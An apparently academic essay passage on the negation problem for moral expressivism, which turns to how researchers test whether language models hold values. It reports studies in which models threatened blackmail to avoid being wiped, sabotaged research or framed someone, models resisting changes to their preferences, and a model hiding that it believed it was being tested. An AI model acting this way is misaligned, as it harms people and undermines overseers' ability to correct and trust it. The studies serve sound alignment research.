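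Schroeder proves that "not wrong" cannot express disapproval of something else. Suppose that "whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *x*. If this is to conflict with disapproval of whistling in the way that inconsistent beliefs conflict, *x* must be inconsistent with whistling. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some *y* that is inconsistent with not whistling. Anyone who does *x* is therefore not whistling, and anyone who does *y* is whistling, so *x* and *y* are inconsistent. It would follow that most people are inconsistent, because they think both that it is all right to whistle and that it is all right not to.

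Expressivists have usually concluded that "murdering is not wrong" expresses a second attitude, tolerance of murdering. This gives Jon a state to be in, but it leaves the conflict unexplained. Schroeder compares tolerance and disapproval with belief, which he calls inconsistency-transmitting:

An attitude *A* transmits inconsistency if and only if it is inconsistent to have *A* towards inconsistent contents.

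It is inconsistent to believe two things that are inconsistent with each other. Intention seems to work the same way, but wondering does not, since a person can wonder whether it will rain and also wonder whether it will stay dry. This principle covers only the same attitude held towards inconsistent things, so it does not apply to disapproving of murder and tolerating murder, which are different attitudes towards the same thing. Schroeder imagines a woman who says that "permissible" and "impermissible" name two separate, unanalysable properties, that nothing can have both, and that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible". Her account makes the right sentences inconsistent, but she has no explanation of why nothing can have both properties.

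The problem is worse for more complex sentences. Someone may disapprove of combining drinking with driving without thinking that drinking is wrong and driving is wrong. So "drinking is wrong and driving is wrong" must express something other than disapproval of the combination, and the negation of that whole sentence must express a further attitude. Horgan and Timmons, who now defend a form of expressivism, accept this result and posit a new kind of attitude for every logical form. Schroeder objects that they are committed to infinitely many conflicts between attitudes and explain none of them.

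### Taking disagreement between plans as basic

Gibbard proposes to explain "not" in terms of disagreement. Suppose Jon plans to leave a party at ten, and his sister, thinking about what to do if she were Jon, plans to stay. They disagree about what to do in his situation. If Jon had both plans, he would disagree with himself. On this approach, to think that murdering is not wrong is to disagree with thinking it wrong. A committed agnostic also refuses to think that murdering is wrong, but he does not disagree with people who think so.

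Pérez Carballo (2019), in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, makes this more precise with Gibbard's 1990 theory. A complete norm puts every act into one of three classes: forbidden (F), required (R), or permitted but not required (P). Simplifying somewhat, we can describe Jon's opinion of murdering by listing the classes that the norms he accepts leave open for it.

- He thinks that murdering is wrong: {F}
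- He thinks that murdering is not wrong: {P, R}
- He thinks that not murdering is wrong: {R}
- He has no opinion: {F, P, R}

All four opinions come out different, and {F} and {P, R} have no member in common, so no complete norm fits both.

Gibbard's 2003 theory does less well. It replaces complete norms with imaginary planners who have settled every question about what to do. Schroeder points out that these planners are never indifferent, since they always decide either to do a thing or not to do it. This removes P from the list, so thinking that an act is not wrong becomes {R}, and the theory implies that everyone who considers whistling permissible considers it a duty. Dreier suggested letting a planner decide that it doesn't matter what she does, which is different from being undecided. That restores P, but Schroeder thinks Gibbard cannot accept it, because his argument that normative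 words pick out natural properties depends on planners who are never indifferent.

A list that distinguishes every opinion still does not explain why any two of them conflict. Schroeder complains that Gibbard describes the state of thinking murder not wrong only as whatever state disagrees with thinking it wrong, and gives no reason to believe that such a state exists. Dreier adds that if expressivists leave disagreement unexplained, the correct explanation may be one they cannot accept. Perhaps people recognise disagreement only because they already take the sentences to describe the world in incompatible ways.

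Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, defend Gibbard by pointing to familiar conflicts that do not consist in having the same attitude towards inconsistent contents. Suppose Rosa is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50 per cent confident that it will not. If she were instead 40 per cent confident that it will not, she would be consistent, even though her attitudes would be towards the same two propositions. So the propositions alone cannot explain what is wrong with her opinions. The problem is that her degrees of confidence add up to more than 100 per cent. If she bets accordingly, she will think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket worth 1 euro if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket worth 1 euro if it does not. If she buys both, she will have paid 1.10 euros for a certain return of 1 euro.

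Preferences can conflict in a similar way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea is inconsistent, even though the drinks are not inconsistent with one another. Liking and disliking a person in exactly the same respect also seems to be a conflict. Baker and Woods sketch two explanations that could cover all these cases. Conflicting attitudes may prevent each other from serving their function, as circular preferences fail to guide a choice, or they may make it unclear what the person thinks or wants. Either explanation could apply to Jon. If moral attitudes help people to coordinate how they treat one another, others cannot coordinate with someone who both disapproves of an act and tolerates it.

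These examples are good evidence that different attitudes can conflict, but they do not remove the worry about having infinitely many unexplained conflicts. Baker and Woods agree that a theory may not have infinitely many unexplained starting points, but they think Gibbard can build complex states out of simple ones. The sentence "lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" would express a state consisting of the dispositions shared by all fully decided planners who accept both parts. If mental states consist in dispositions, as functionalists hold, there should be some such set of dispositions, even if no ordinary word names it.

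An expressivist explanation might also count too much as inconsistency. G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". A person who believed this would have clashing attitudes, but the sentence could be true. If every clash between attitudes made the corresponding sentences inconsistent, this one would be a contradiction. Baker and Woods answer that expressivists should explain the difference by the wording of the sentences. "Murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" are logically inconsistent because of the word "not" and the way the sentences are built. Realists also have to mention words like "not" to distinguish logical inconsistency from other kinds. For example, "this is water" and "this is not H2O" cannot both be true, but nobody could discover that by logic.

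### Being for

Schroeder's own solution is to find another place for "not" by dividing disapproval into two parts. He compares disapproval with an imaginary attitude, believing-green, which "grass is green" would express towards grass. Believing-green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green, so the "not" in "grass is not green" can go between them. If nobody could analyse believing-green in this way, "grass is not green" would raise the same problem as "murdering is not wrong".

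For moral judgements, Schroeder replaces belief with a general favourable attitude that he calls being for. Someone who is for doing something tends to do it, other things being equal. To disapprove of murdering is to be for blaming people for murdering. Jon's opinions then become:

| Claim about Jon | Version with being for |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for murdering. |
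| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | Jon is not for blaming for murdering. |
| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | Jon is for not blaming for murdering. |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for not murdering. |

Tolerance and disapproval are now the same attitude towards inconsistent things, blaming and not blaming. If being for transmits inconsistency as belief does, the conflict has an explanation. Schroeder can also explain Geach's best-known argument, which runs: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong; so getting your little brother to lie is wrong. Let *a* stand for blaming for lying and *b* for blaming for getting your little brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises is for:

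*a* ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *b*)

Someone who denies the conclusion is for ¬*b*. By ordinary logic, nobody can do both *b* and ¬*b*. This explanation requires no new kind of attitude, however long the sentence gets.

This explains the structure of moral thought much better than a list of attitudes that happen to conflict. But it assumes that being for two incompatible things is inconsistent, and the same isn't true of every favourable attitude. Someone can favour both going out this evening and staying in without making a mistake. So being for has to resemble intention more than desire. Even intention is an uncertain model, since some philosophers think inconsistent intentions are irrational only because intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, the inconsistency comes from those beliefs.

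Explaining the judgment that an act is wrong as being for blaming people for it also causes trouble. A doctor may be for not blaming addicts for lying, because blame makes them worse, and still think their lies wrong. This is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem again. Schroeder says that blaming is only an example and that avoiding, or some other activity, would do as well. He is right about the logic, but an account of valuing has to specify the activity.

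The largest problem comes from sentences that mix moral and non-moral claims. "Murdering is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent with "murdering is not wrong" and also with "grass is not green". If all inconsistency between sentences comes from having one attitude towards inconsistent contents, all these sentences must express the same attitude. So the belief that grass is green must be a way of being for something. Expressivists began by contrasting beliefs with states like the shopper's list, but they would have to explain the detective's list as a special case of the shopper's. Schroeder thinks that expressivists should accept this, but he is not an expressivist, and he finds the view less plausible as more of its commitments become clear. Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, develops the idea more sympathetically, treating the judgement that murder is wrong as a disposition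 to be for blaming for murder. Baker and Woods would rather reject the assumption that all inconsistency comes from having one attitude towards inconsistent contents, since beliefs and intentions seem to conflict directly although they are different attitudes.

### Dividing inconsistency into facts and norms

Shiller, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, argues that expressivists do not need a hidden structure, because the word "inconsistent" covers two kinds of claim that they can deal with separately. The descriptive claim is that people tend not to have both attitudes at once, and that if they do, they feel a tension that makes them think again or weakens one of the attitudes. The normative claim is that people ought not to have both attitudes, and ought to feel some pressure to change their minds if they do.

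For the descriptive part, Shiller relies on functional roles. A state that could easily coexist with disapproval of murder would not be tolerance of murder, just as a state that never combined with beliefs to produce action would not be a desire. On this account, we need no further explanation of why the two attitudes exclude each other, although neuroscientists may one day explain how brains come to have states with these roles. Shiller does not think the endless variety of moral attitudes poses a special difficulty, because people can also have an endless variety of beliefs, and nobody yet knows how brains manage that. The mechanisms that produce beliefs may have been adapted to produce moral judgements, and their logical structure may have carried over.

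He says that expressivists should not try to explain the normative part at all. Every moral theory has some norms that it does not derive from others, and "don't both disapprove of a thing and tolerate it" can be one of them. An expressivist about all norms thinks that people who assert this norm are expressing an attitude, so accepting it does not commit her to a Platonic fact. If the norm has no explanation, Dreier need not worry that it has a hidden one that expressivists could not accept.

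An obvious objection is that the expressivist will need infinitely many such norms, one for each pair of conflicting attitudes. Shiller replies that this would matter when choosing between moral theories, but not here, because expressivism is a psychological theory. He compares this to research on animal minds, where many people's certainty that it is wrong to torture dogs is no evidence that dogs are conscious. Likewise, he thinks, a preference for tidy norms is no evidence about what moral judgements are.

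Shiller's division shows where a naturalist can expect help from psychology, but his treatment of the normative part is harder to accept. Suppose that Jon both disapproves of murdering and tolerates it, feels no discomfort, and says that he likes having a mind with room for everything. If Shiller's descriptive claim is right, Jon must at least be an unusual case, since his states lack some of their typical role. But if we still count them as disapproval and tolerance, the expressivist can add only that she is against combining them. She may be right, and she can say so firmly, yet calling Jon inconsistent seems different from objecting to his taste. Shiller admits that he cannot say exactly how this clash differs from the one in Moore's sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." As a clue, he notes that a person can easily suppose that it is raining and that she does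 not believe it, but cannot in the same way suppose that murdering is both wrong and not wrong. An expressivist could add this difference to the descriptive role of the attitudes.

Shiller calls the outcome a "stalemate". Realists will say he has left out the real norms, and expressivists will say there is nothing more to explain. This is a small instance of the circularity in expressivism about rationality, so an expressivist who found the general circularity harmless can say the same of this instance.

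### Whether realists owe the same explanation

Realists say that it is inconsistent to believe that murdering is wrong and that it is not wrong because the two beliefs cannot both be true. But people often have attitudes towards things that cannot both be true. A novelist can imagine that Napoleon won at Waterloo while believing that he lost. A patient can fear that an operation will go ahead and also fear that it will not. Realists therefore need to add that belief is the kind of attitude that should not have inconsistent contents, which looks very much like what they asked expressivists to explain. According to a review of *Being For* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder, who developed his proposal in that book, thinks that nobody has satisfactorily explained even this familiar kind of inconsistency.

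A realist may answer that belief aims at truth, and that someone with inconsistent beliefs must fail to achieve that aim. If "aims" describes a function, at least one of the beliefs must fail to perform it, and an expressivist can say something similar about plans that cannot both be carried out. If it means that people ought to believe only what is true, the realist has relied on a norm and has to explain where it comes from. The norm is also open to dispute. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also believe, because she knows how often authors make mistakes, that at least one sentence is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers think she is reasonable.

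Pérez Carballo goes further and argues that the realist has the explanation backwards. Suppose someone asks why Boston is colder than Canberra, and you answer that it is 20 degrees in Boston and 85 in Canberra, and 20 is less than 85. This explains nothing, since we gave Boston the smaller number partly because it is colder. Pérez Carballo thinks we likewise assign contents to beliefs partly to keep track of how the beliefs relate to one another, so the contents cannot explain those relations.

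The comparison leaves a gap, as Pérez Carballo recognises, since inconsistency might not be one of the relations that contents reflect. He tries to close it with the case of Lars, who wrongly thinks that cats and dogs always go about together, so whenever he learns that there is a dog in the house, or that there is a cat, he comes to believe that there is a dog and a cat. The presence of a dog or a cat reliably causes this belief, so a theory based on causes alone would imply that he believes only that there is a dog or a cat. A theory could avoid this mistake by taking into account that his belief is inconsistent with believing that there are no cats in the house. But it would then be using inconsistency to identify the content, and could not also use the content to explain the inconsistency.

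Pérez Carballo does not claim that this is the only way to deal with Lars, and his argument applies only to people who think that content can be explained in other terms. Naturalistic realists think so, and the argument is a strong reply to them. But it is risky for expressivists. If inconsistency helps determine what beliefs are about, and inconsistency is a matter of what it is irrational to believe, then content depends on norms of rationality, as the critics of naturalism said. An expressivist who uses this argument needs to describe inconsistency in natural terms, for example with Köhler's causal account.

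Logicians also disagree about how to explain the word "not". Bilateralists explain it by a basic conflict between assenting to a sentence and dissenting from it. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder use this idea to defend expressivism. They argue that it explains at least as much as a theory with a single basic attitude, which has to stipulate inconsistency somewhere else. If they are right, an account of inconsistency can reasonably start from a conflict between two attitudes towards one thing, even for descriptive sentences such as "Grass is green".

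The comparison with belief therefore answers the charge that only expressivists leave inconsistency unexplained, but it does not explain why inconsistent attitudes are irrational. A critic who thinks that norms of rationality lie outside nature can accept that beliefs about grass depend on them too, since she never objected to such norms. A naturalist learns only that her problem does not come from expressivism.

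Realists also have an advantage over many expressivists, because they can cover every case, moral, non-moral and mixed, with one principle about belief, even if they cannot explain that principle. Gibbard and Shiller need principles about other attitudes as well, and Schroeder can use a single principle only by treating belief as a way of being for something. Köhler's view that value judgements are beliefs requires neither move, since the same causal account of inconsistency applies to beliefs about lying and beliefs about grass. But it does not explain why people should avoid inconsistent beliefs.

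## Describing the values of an AI system

Researchers who ask whether an AI system has values usually begin by testing whether its choices are consistent. Most study language models, programs that engineers train to predict the next words in large amounts of text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If a model produces the sentence "I value honesty", that is weak evidence that it values honesty, because people have written many such sentences and the model has learned to produce similar text. When researchers say that a model prefers one thing to another, they usually mean only that it picks the first more often. Lewis, Blackburn and Gibbard all thought that valuing takes more than this, and their accounts require different evidence.

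| Candidate state | Evidence that a system has it | What its own report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | It makes the same choice when the wording and setting change, and chooses similarly in new cases | How it describes its choices, which may not match them |
| Preference about preferences | Given the chance to keep or lose a preference, it acts to keep it, and not just for the side effects | That it says it wants to keep the preference |
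| Accepted norm | It defends the norm in open discussion, responds to demands for consistency, and acts on the norm in unfamiliar situations | Part of the state, since avowing a norm is part of accepting it |
| Plan | What it settles on for an imagined situation is what it does when it is in one | The content of the plan, but not whether it would carry it out |

Ruth's friends can compare what she says about honesty with how she has acted over the years, but many studies of models contain little besides the models' own statements.

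### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Smaller models produced more cycles. Larger models also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option their earlier choices ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

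Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these values are alarming. They calculated from many of GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives in different countries that the OpenAI model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny ranking nationalities if asked directly.

The possible denial matters for whether this is a value. Like Nora, who wants cigarettes without valuing them, GPT-4o might have a bias left over from its training that conflicts with everything else it would defend. Or its denial might be insincere, like the polite answer of a bigot who knows what not to say. The choices do not settle which is true, and they are also answers to a question about what the model would prefer. So the conflict is between two kinds of report, and the short answers are not obviously the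 sincere ones.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later put the preferences to a harder test. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-step ladder for each outcome. One ladder runs from faint contentment, through ordinary happiness, to happiness more intense than a person has ever felt, each lasting ten minutes. When asked to choose between two steps on the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average.

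Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times. A model should be at least as likely to pick intense happiness over an alternative as it is to pick ordinary happiness over the same alternative. They counted a ladder as passing only if the model was at least as likely to choose each step as the one before it. Across 16 versions of various models, an average of 59.5 per cent of ladders passed. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the same laboratory, gives an example in which the alternative is saving one alligator from death. The model GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness over saving the alligator when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the best of a person's life to better than ever.

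Model size did not explain which models did well. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Switching reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Scores also varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89 per cent on ladders about life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom and 43 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

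The pass rate can be both too strict and too lenient. A model fails even if its rate of choosing the ladder falls only from 90 to 85 per cent. Many failures are probably more serious than that, since the researchers report that most choices were close to all or nothing. But a model passes if it ignores the ladder and always saves the alligator. This may have helped the top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were nearly flat.

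The results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they first appear to. A step's position on its ladder predicted well the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. Their measure of predictive success averaged 91.8 per cent, where 100 per cent is perfect, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the steps. Models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but not consistently enough for a single ranking to predict all their choices. The same is true of many people, who still value things, although their inconsistency makes it harder to say exactly what they value.

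### What a fitted ranking assumes

To turn choices into a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues suppose that the utility a model gives to an outcome varies randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is:

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time. A researcher who uses this formula assumes that the model usually picks what it values more and that exceptions are random. A researcher who also averages over both orders assumes that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent between all the options, rather than having strong preferences masked by a habit of answering "A".

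These assumptions are sensible, but the choices alone could not have established them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why. They were thinking of AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the scores into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Let π be the agent's behaviour in every possible situation. An observer who knows π has to find a pair for which:

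*p*(*R*) = π

Some absurd pairs meet this condition.

1. The agent values nothing. *R* is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the scores are.
2. The agent values exactly what it does. *R* gives 1 to each action it takes and 0 to all others, and the planner picks the highest score.
3. The agent hates everything it does. *R* gives −1 to each action it takes and 0 to all others, and the planner picks the lowest score.

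Watching the agent for longer does not help, because π already includes everything it would do. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the absurd pairs consists of π and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

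The same method shows that choosing the simplest explanation does not distinguish an agent's preferences from their opposites. As with Rosa's bets, if both what the agent wants and how it chooses are reversed, its behaviour stays the same, and the program's length changes only slightly. The proof assumes that operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that an explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each bias.

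Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The result is awkward for Horwich, who wanted scientists to choose between two accounts of Ruth's lies partly by how simple each account is. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the scientists must rely mostly on what they already know, including how Ruth's mind works.

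The alligator example shows the problem in practice. Perhaps GLM-4.5 Hybrid values human happiness more when it is more intense, and made two mistakes. Or perhaps it made no mistakes, and prefers mild happiness to ordinary happiness when an alligator's life is at stake. The second explanation resembles the suggestion that Ruth values honesty-except-when-tired-and-embarrassed, and most people would reject it for the same reason. But a researcher who rejects it has decided which of the model's choices to count as mistakes.

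A naturalist can try to make that decision on causal grounds. If a dip disappears when the model has time to reason, it was probably a slip. GPT-5.4's score on life and species rose from 56 to 90 per cent with reasoning, so many of its failures there look like slips. Its score on religion rose only from 7 to 10 per cent, and there may be no fact about what it prefers there. This test is good, but it assumes that a model shows what it values when it reasons at length, and a critic will ask why those conditions count and others do not. Gibbard's later theory offers an answer that is not purely descriptive. Suppose two researchers agree about every choice GLM-4.5 Hybrid makes but disagree about whether it slipped. On his view, they disagree about what to choose if one is in the model's position.

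### Looking inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, but researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to these numbers could predict the utilities they had inferred from the model's choices, and did so better in larger models. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that the models have no preferences and merely produce answers. But a network can contain information that does not affect what it does. Reversing the formula's sign makes it predict the opposite utilities, so researchers cannot tell from the activations which outcomes the model is for until they find out what the activations cause.

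Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, went further by changing the activations. They tested whether models distinguish different kinds of good, as people do when they tell a good deed from a well-formed sentence. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral quality and grammar varied independently. One described, in correct English, donating a kidney to a stranger, and others described the same act with more and more errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. The correlation was 0.58 in GPT-3.5, and 0.46 and 0.33 in two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water at 9.29.

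Qwen also confused morality with economic value. In a second set of sentences, a watch or clock of known price appeared in the background of a good or bad act, and Qwen's estimates of economic value followed the morality of the act much more closely than the price of the object. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, separated morality from grammar about as well as people did. To find the source of the confusion, Cho and colleagues compared activations for morally good and bad sentences, which gave them a direction in the network that corresponds to moral quality. Removing or reversing the activations along that direction corrected the confusion.

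This is the kind of evidence a functionalist wants, but it also brings back the specification problem. If a single state raises a model's ratings of kind acts, tidy grammar and expensive watches, that state is at best a vague approval. Calling it a moral judgement would be like calling the fan who boos her team a moral critic. Even a model that distinguishes the three may not value anything. Matching people's moral ratings is not enough to show that it does, since the models that confused grammar with morality also matched them, with correlations of 0.91 or more, and an anthropologist could predict equally well the opinions of a society whose morality she rejects.

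### Wanting to keep a preference

Lewis and Blackburn would look for a system's attitudes towards its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested for something like this by taking pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, describing a future in which the model's preference had flipped, and asking it to compare that future with other outcomes. Larger models tended to rank a future lower when it reversed a stronger preference. The researchers call this a decline in corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to one's values, and note that it does not show models actively resisting such changes.

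This looks like evidence of a preference about preferences, but the junior manager who wanted to like golf shows why it may not be. A person who wants peace has a reason to avoid becoming someone who wants war, since she might then help to start one. She might want to keep her present preference only as a means to peace. A better test would describe a future in which the model's preference flips but the model never again makes a choice that depends on it. Blackburn imagined offering someone a pill that would make her indifferent to cruelty. For a language model, the equivalent of the pill is retraining, so his test would go further and give the model a real opportunity to prevent the change. A developer may have good reasons to hope that the model would not refuse retraining, even when the preference is a good one.

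### Norms that carry over to new situations

A person who accepts a norm tends to act on it even in situations that nobody mentioned when she learned it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in versions of Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one test, the model handled a fictional company's email and learned that an employee was about to have the model wiped and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Two other tests offered a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 22 per cent of the time across the three tests.

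The researchers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then tried examples much less like the tests, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice guided by Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave. With about a tenth as much training text, the rate fell to around 1 per cent, and the model also did better on a broader set of checks. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

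Gibbard's planning account would lead us to expect the advice training to succeed. On that account, to judge that a user should not deceive her employer is to plan not to do so if in her position. A system that forms such plans while giving advice should act on them when it faces a similar choice itself. Other explanations are possible. For instance, the training may have made ethical considerations more prominent in all the model's output. But an account on which advice is only talk about other people would not have predicted the result.

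Acceptance of a norm should also survive changes that are irrelevant to it, but the evidence that it does is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on temptations like those in the tests, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than a later model in situations unlike its training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, many trained norms are closer to what Gibbard calls internalised norms, like the habit of standing a certain distance from strangers, than to norms the system accepts.

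Asking a model what it values does not settle the question. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model does not yet fully identify with the character. This resembles Smith's example of the person who knows that etiquette requires a certain kind of reply but does not care, since a model can describe the norms Claude is supposed to have without having them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it is unclear what "you" refers to when a model can take on many characters.

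Reports also depend on how people ask for them. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models and 35 people rank the same 140 moral statements, which forced them to put some values below others. Rewording the instructions noticeably changed the models' results. The researchers treat the reasons the models gave for their rankings as explanations after the fact, and warn that stated values need not match behaviour.

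Reports can be incomplete as well as unsteady. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which it believed it was being tested and did not say so. Such a belief affects behavioural evidence too, since a person who knows she is being watched may be honest only for that reason. Lindsey adds that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. However, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a 2025 paper that found evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. The ability to introspect makes a system's reports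 better evidence, but researchers still have to check them against something else.

### Whether models value anything at all

All this evidence bears on valuing only if a language model can have attitudes. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on most theories of mind some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a group of characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character consists of a language model connected to a text file that stores its observations, goals and plans. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning.

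If desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, this character wanted a party. An interpretationist like Davidson would agree, because attributing that goal to the character makes sense of a long series of conversations that otherwise have little in common. On a third view, a desire is an inner representation with the right causes and effects, and the character has such a representation, written in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that some theories imply otherwise. One identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure, so a system without conscious experience would have none. Another defines mental states by the details of human psychology, which these systems may not share.

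Their argument is persuasive about desire, but it shows how little some accounts of valuing require. Suppose a programmer adds the sentence "You want to want to give parties" to the character's file. On Lewis's account, it seems, the character now values giving parties, provided the sentence affects its behaviour in the usual ways. Few people would accept that without knowing whether the character would defend the practice if a neighbour called it a waste of money, or object if the programmer were about to delete the line. Gibbard's account of moral judgement requires something that may be harder to supply. If judging an act wrong is planning to feel guilt and resentment over it, a system that cannot have these feelings can decide what to do but cannot judge anything wrong. Köhler's account is less restrictive, at least for value judgements in general, since a belief can direct a system's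 other states whether or not the system feels anything.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard for saying that an AI has an ethics of its own. The system must work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to do what is right according to them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines these capacities by their function and does not require consciousness. He draws an analogy with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on massive search and on human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo discovered Go strategies that professional players later studied. Lu thinks that current language models are closer to Deep Blue, because they produce moral sentences by predicting words and their restraint comes from constraints that engineers imposed.

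Lu is right that a system that only follows imposed rules does not value what the rules protect. But it is hard to argue that the origin of a principle decides whether someone values what it protects. Ruth's parents taught her to be honest by praising her, and most people never derive their moral principles from anything. Whether honesty is Ruth's own value depends on how it works in her now, including whether she would defend it and revise it. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce a little of this, since models that had learned to give reasons behaved better in cases the training did not cover. Researchers could test whether the models also revise their principles when someone points out an inconsistency, and whether they keep to the revision.

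A more thorough sceptic denies that there is anyone there to do the valuing. According to Ajayi and colleagues, some researchers regard a language model as a superposition of a vast number of possible characters with no stable identity. On this view, a model that answers a moral question is continuing a text in which some character answers it. MINT finds strong support for part of this view in GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. It passed the ladder test only 10.1 per cent of the time, while the version trained as an assistant passed 79.5 per cent of the time without reasoning. The gap may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers scored the base model by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer. These rarely tie, so even tiny dips count as failures.

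If further training selects one character and makes it stable, the sceptic needs a reason to deny that the resulting system values anything. An actor can play an honest character without valuing honesty, but he also has a life offstage in which he may lie. A system that never left its role would have no other life to compare with it. Claude Sonnet 4 did partly leave its role when the story gave the AI another name, and this is the best evidence for comparing it to an actor. The evidence is not conclusive, since many people also behave worse when they are anonymous, and we do not infer that they value nothing.
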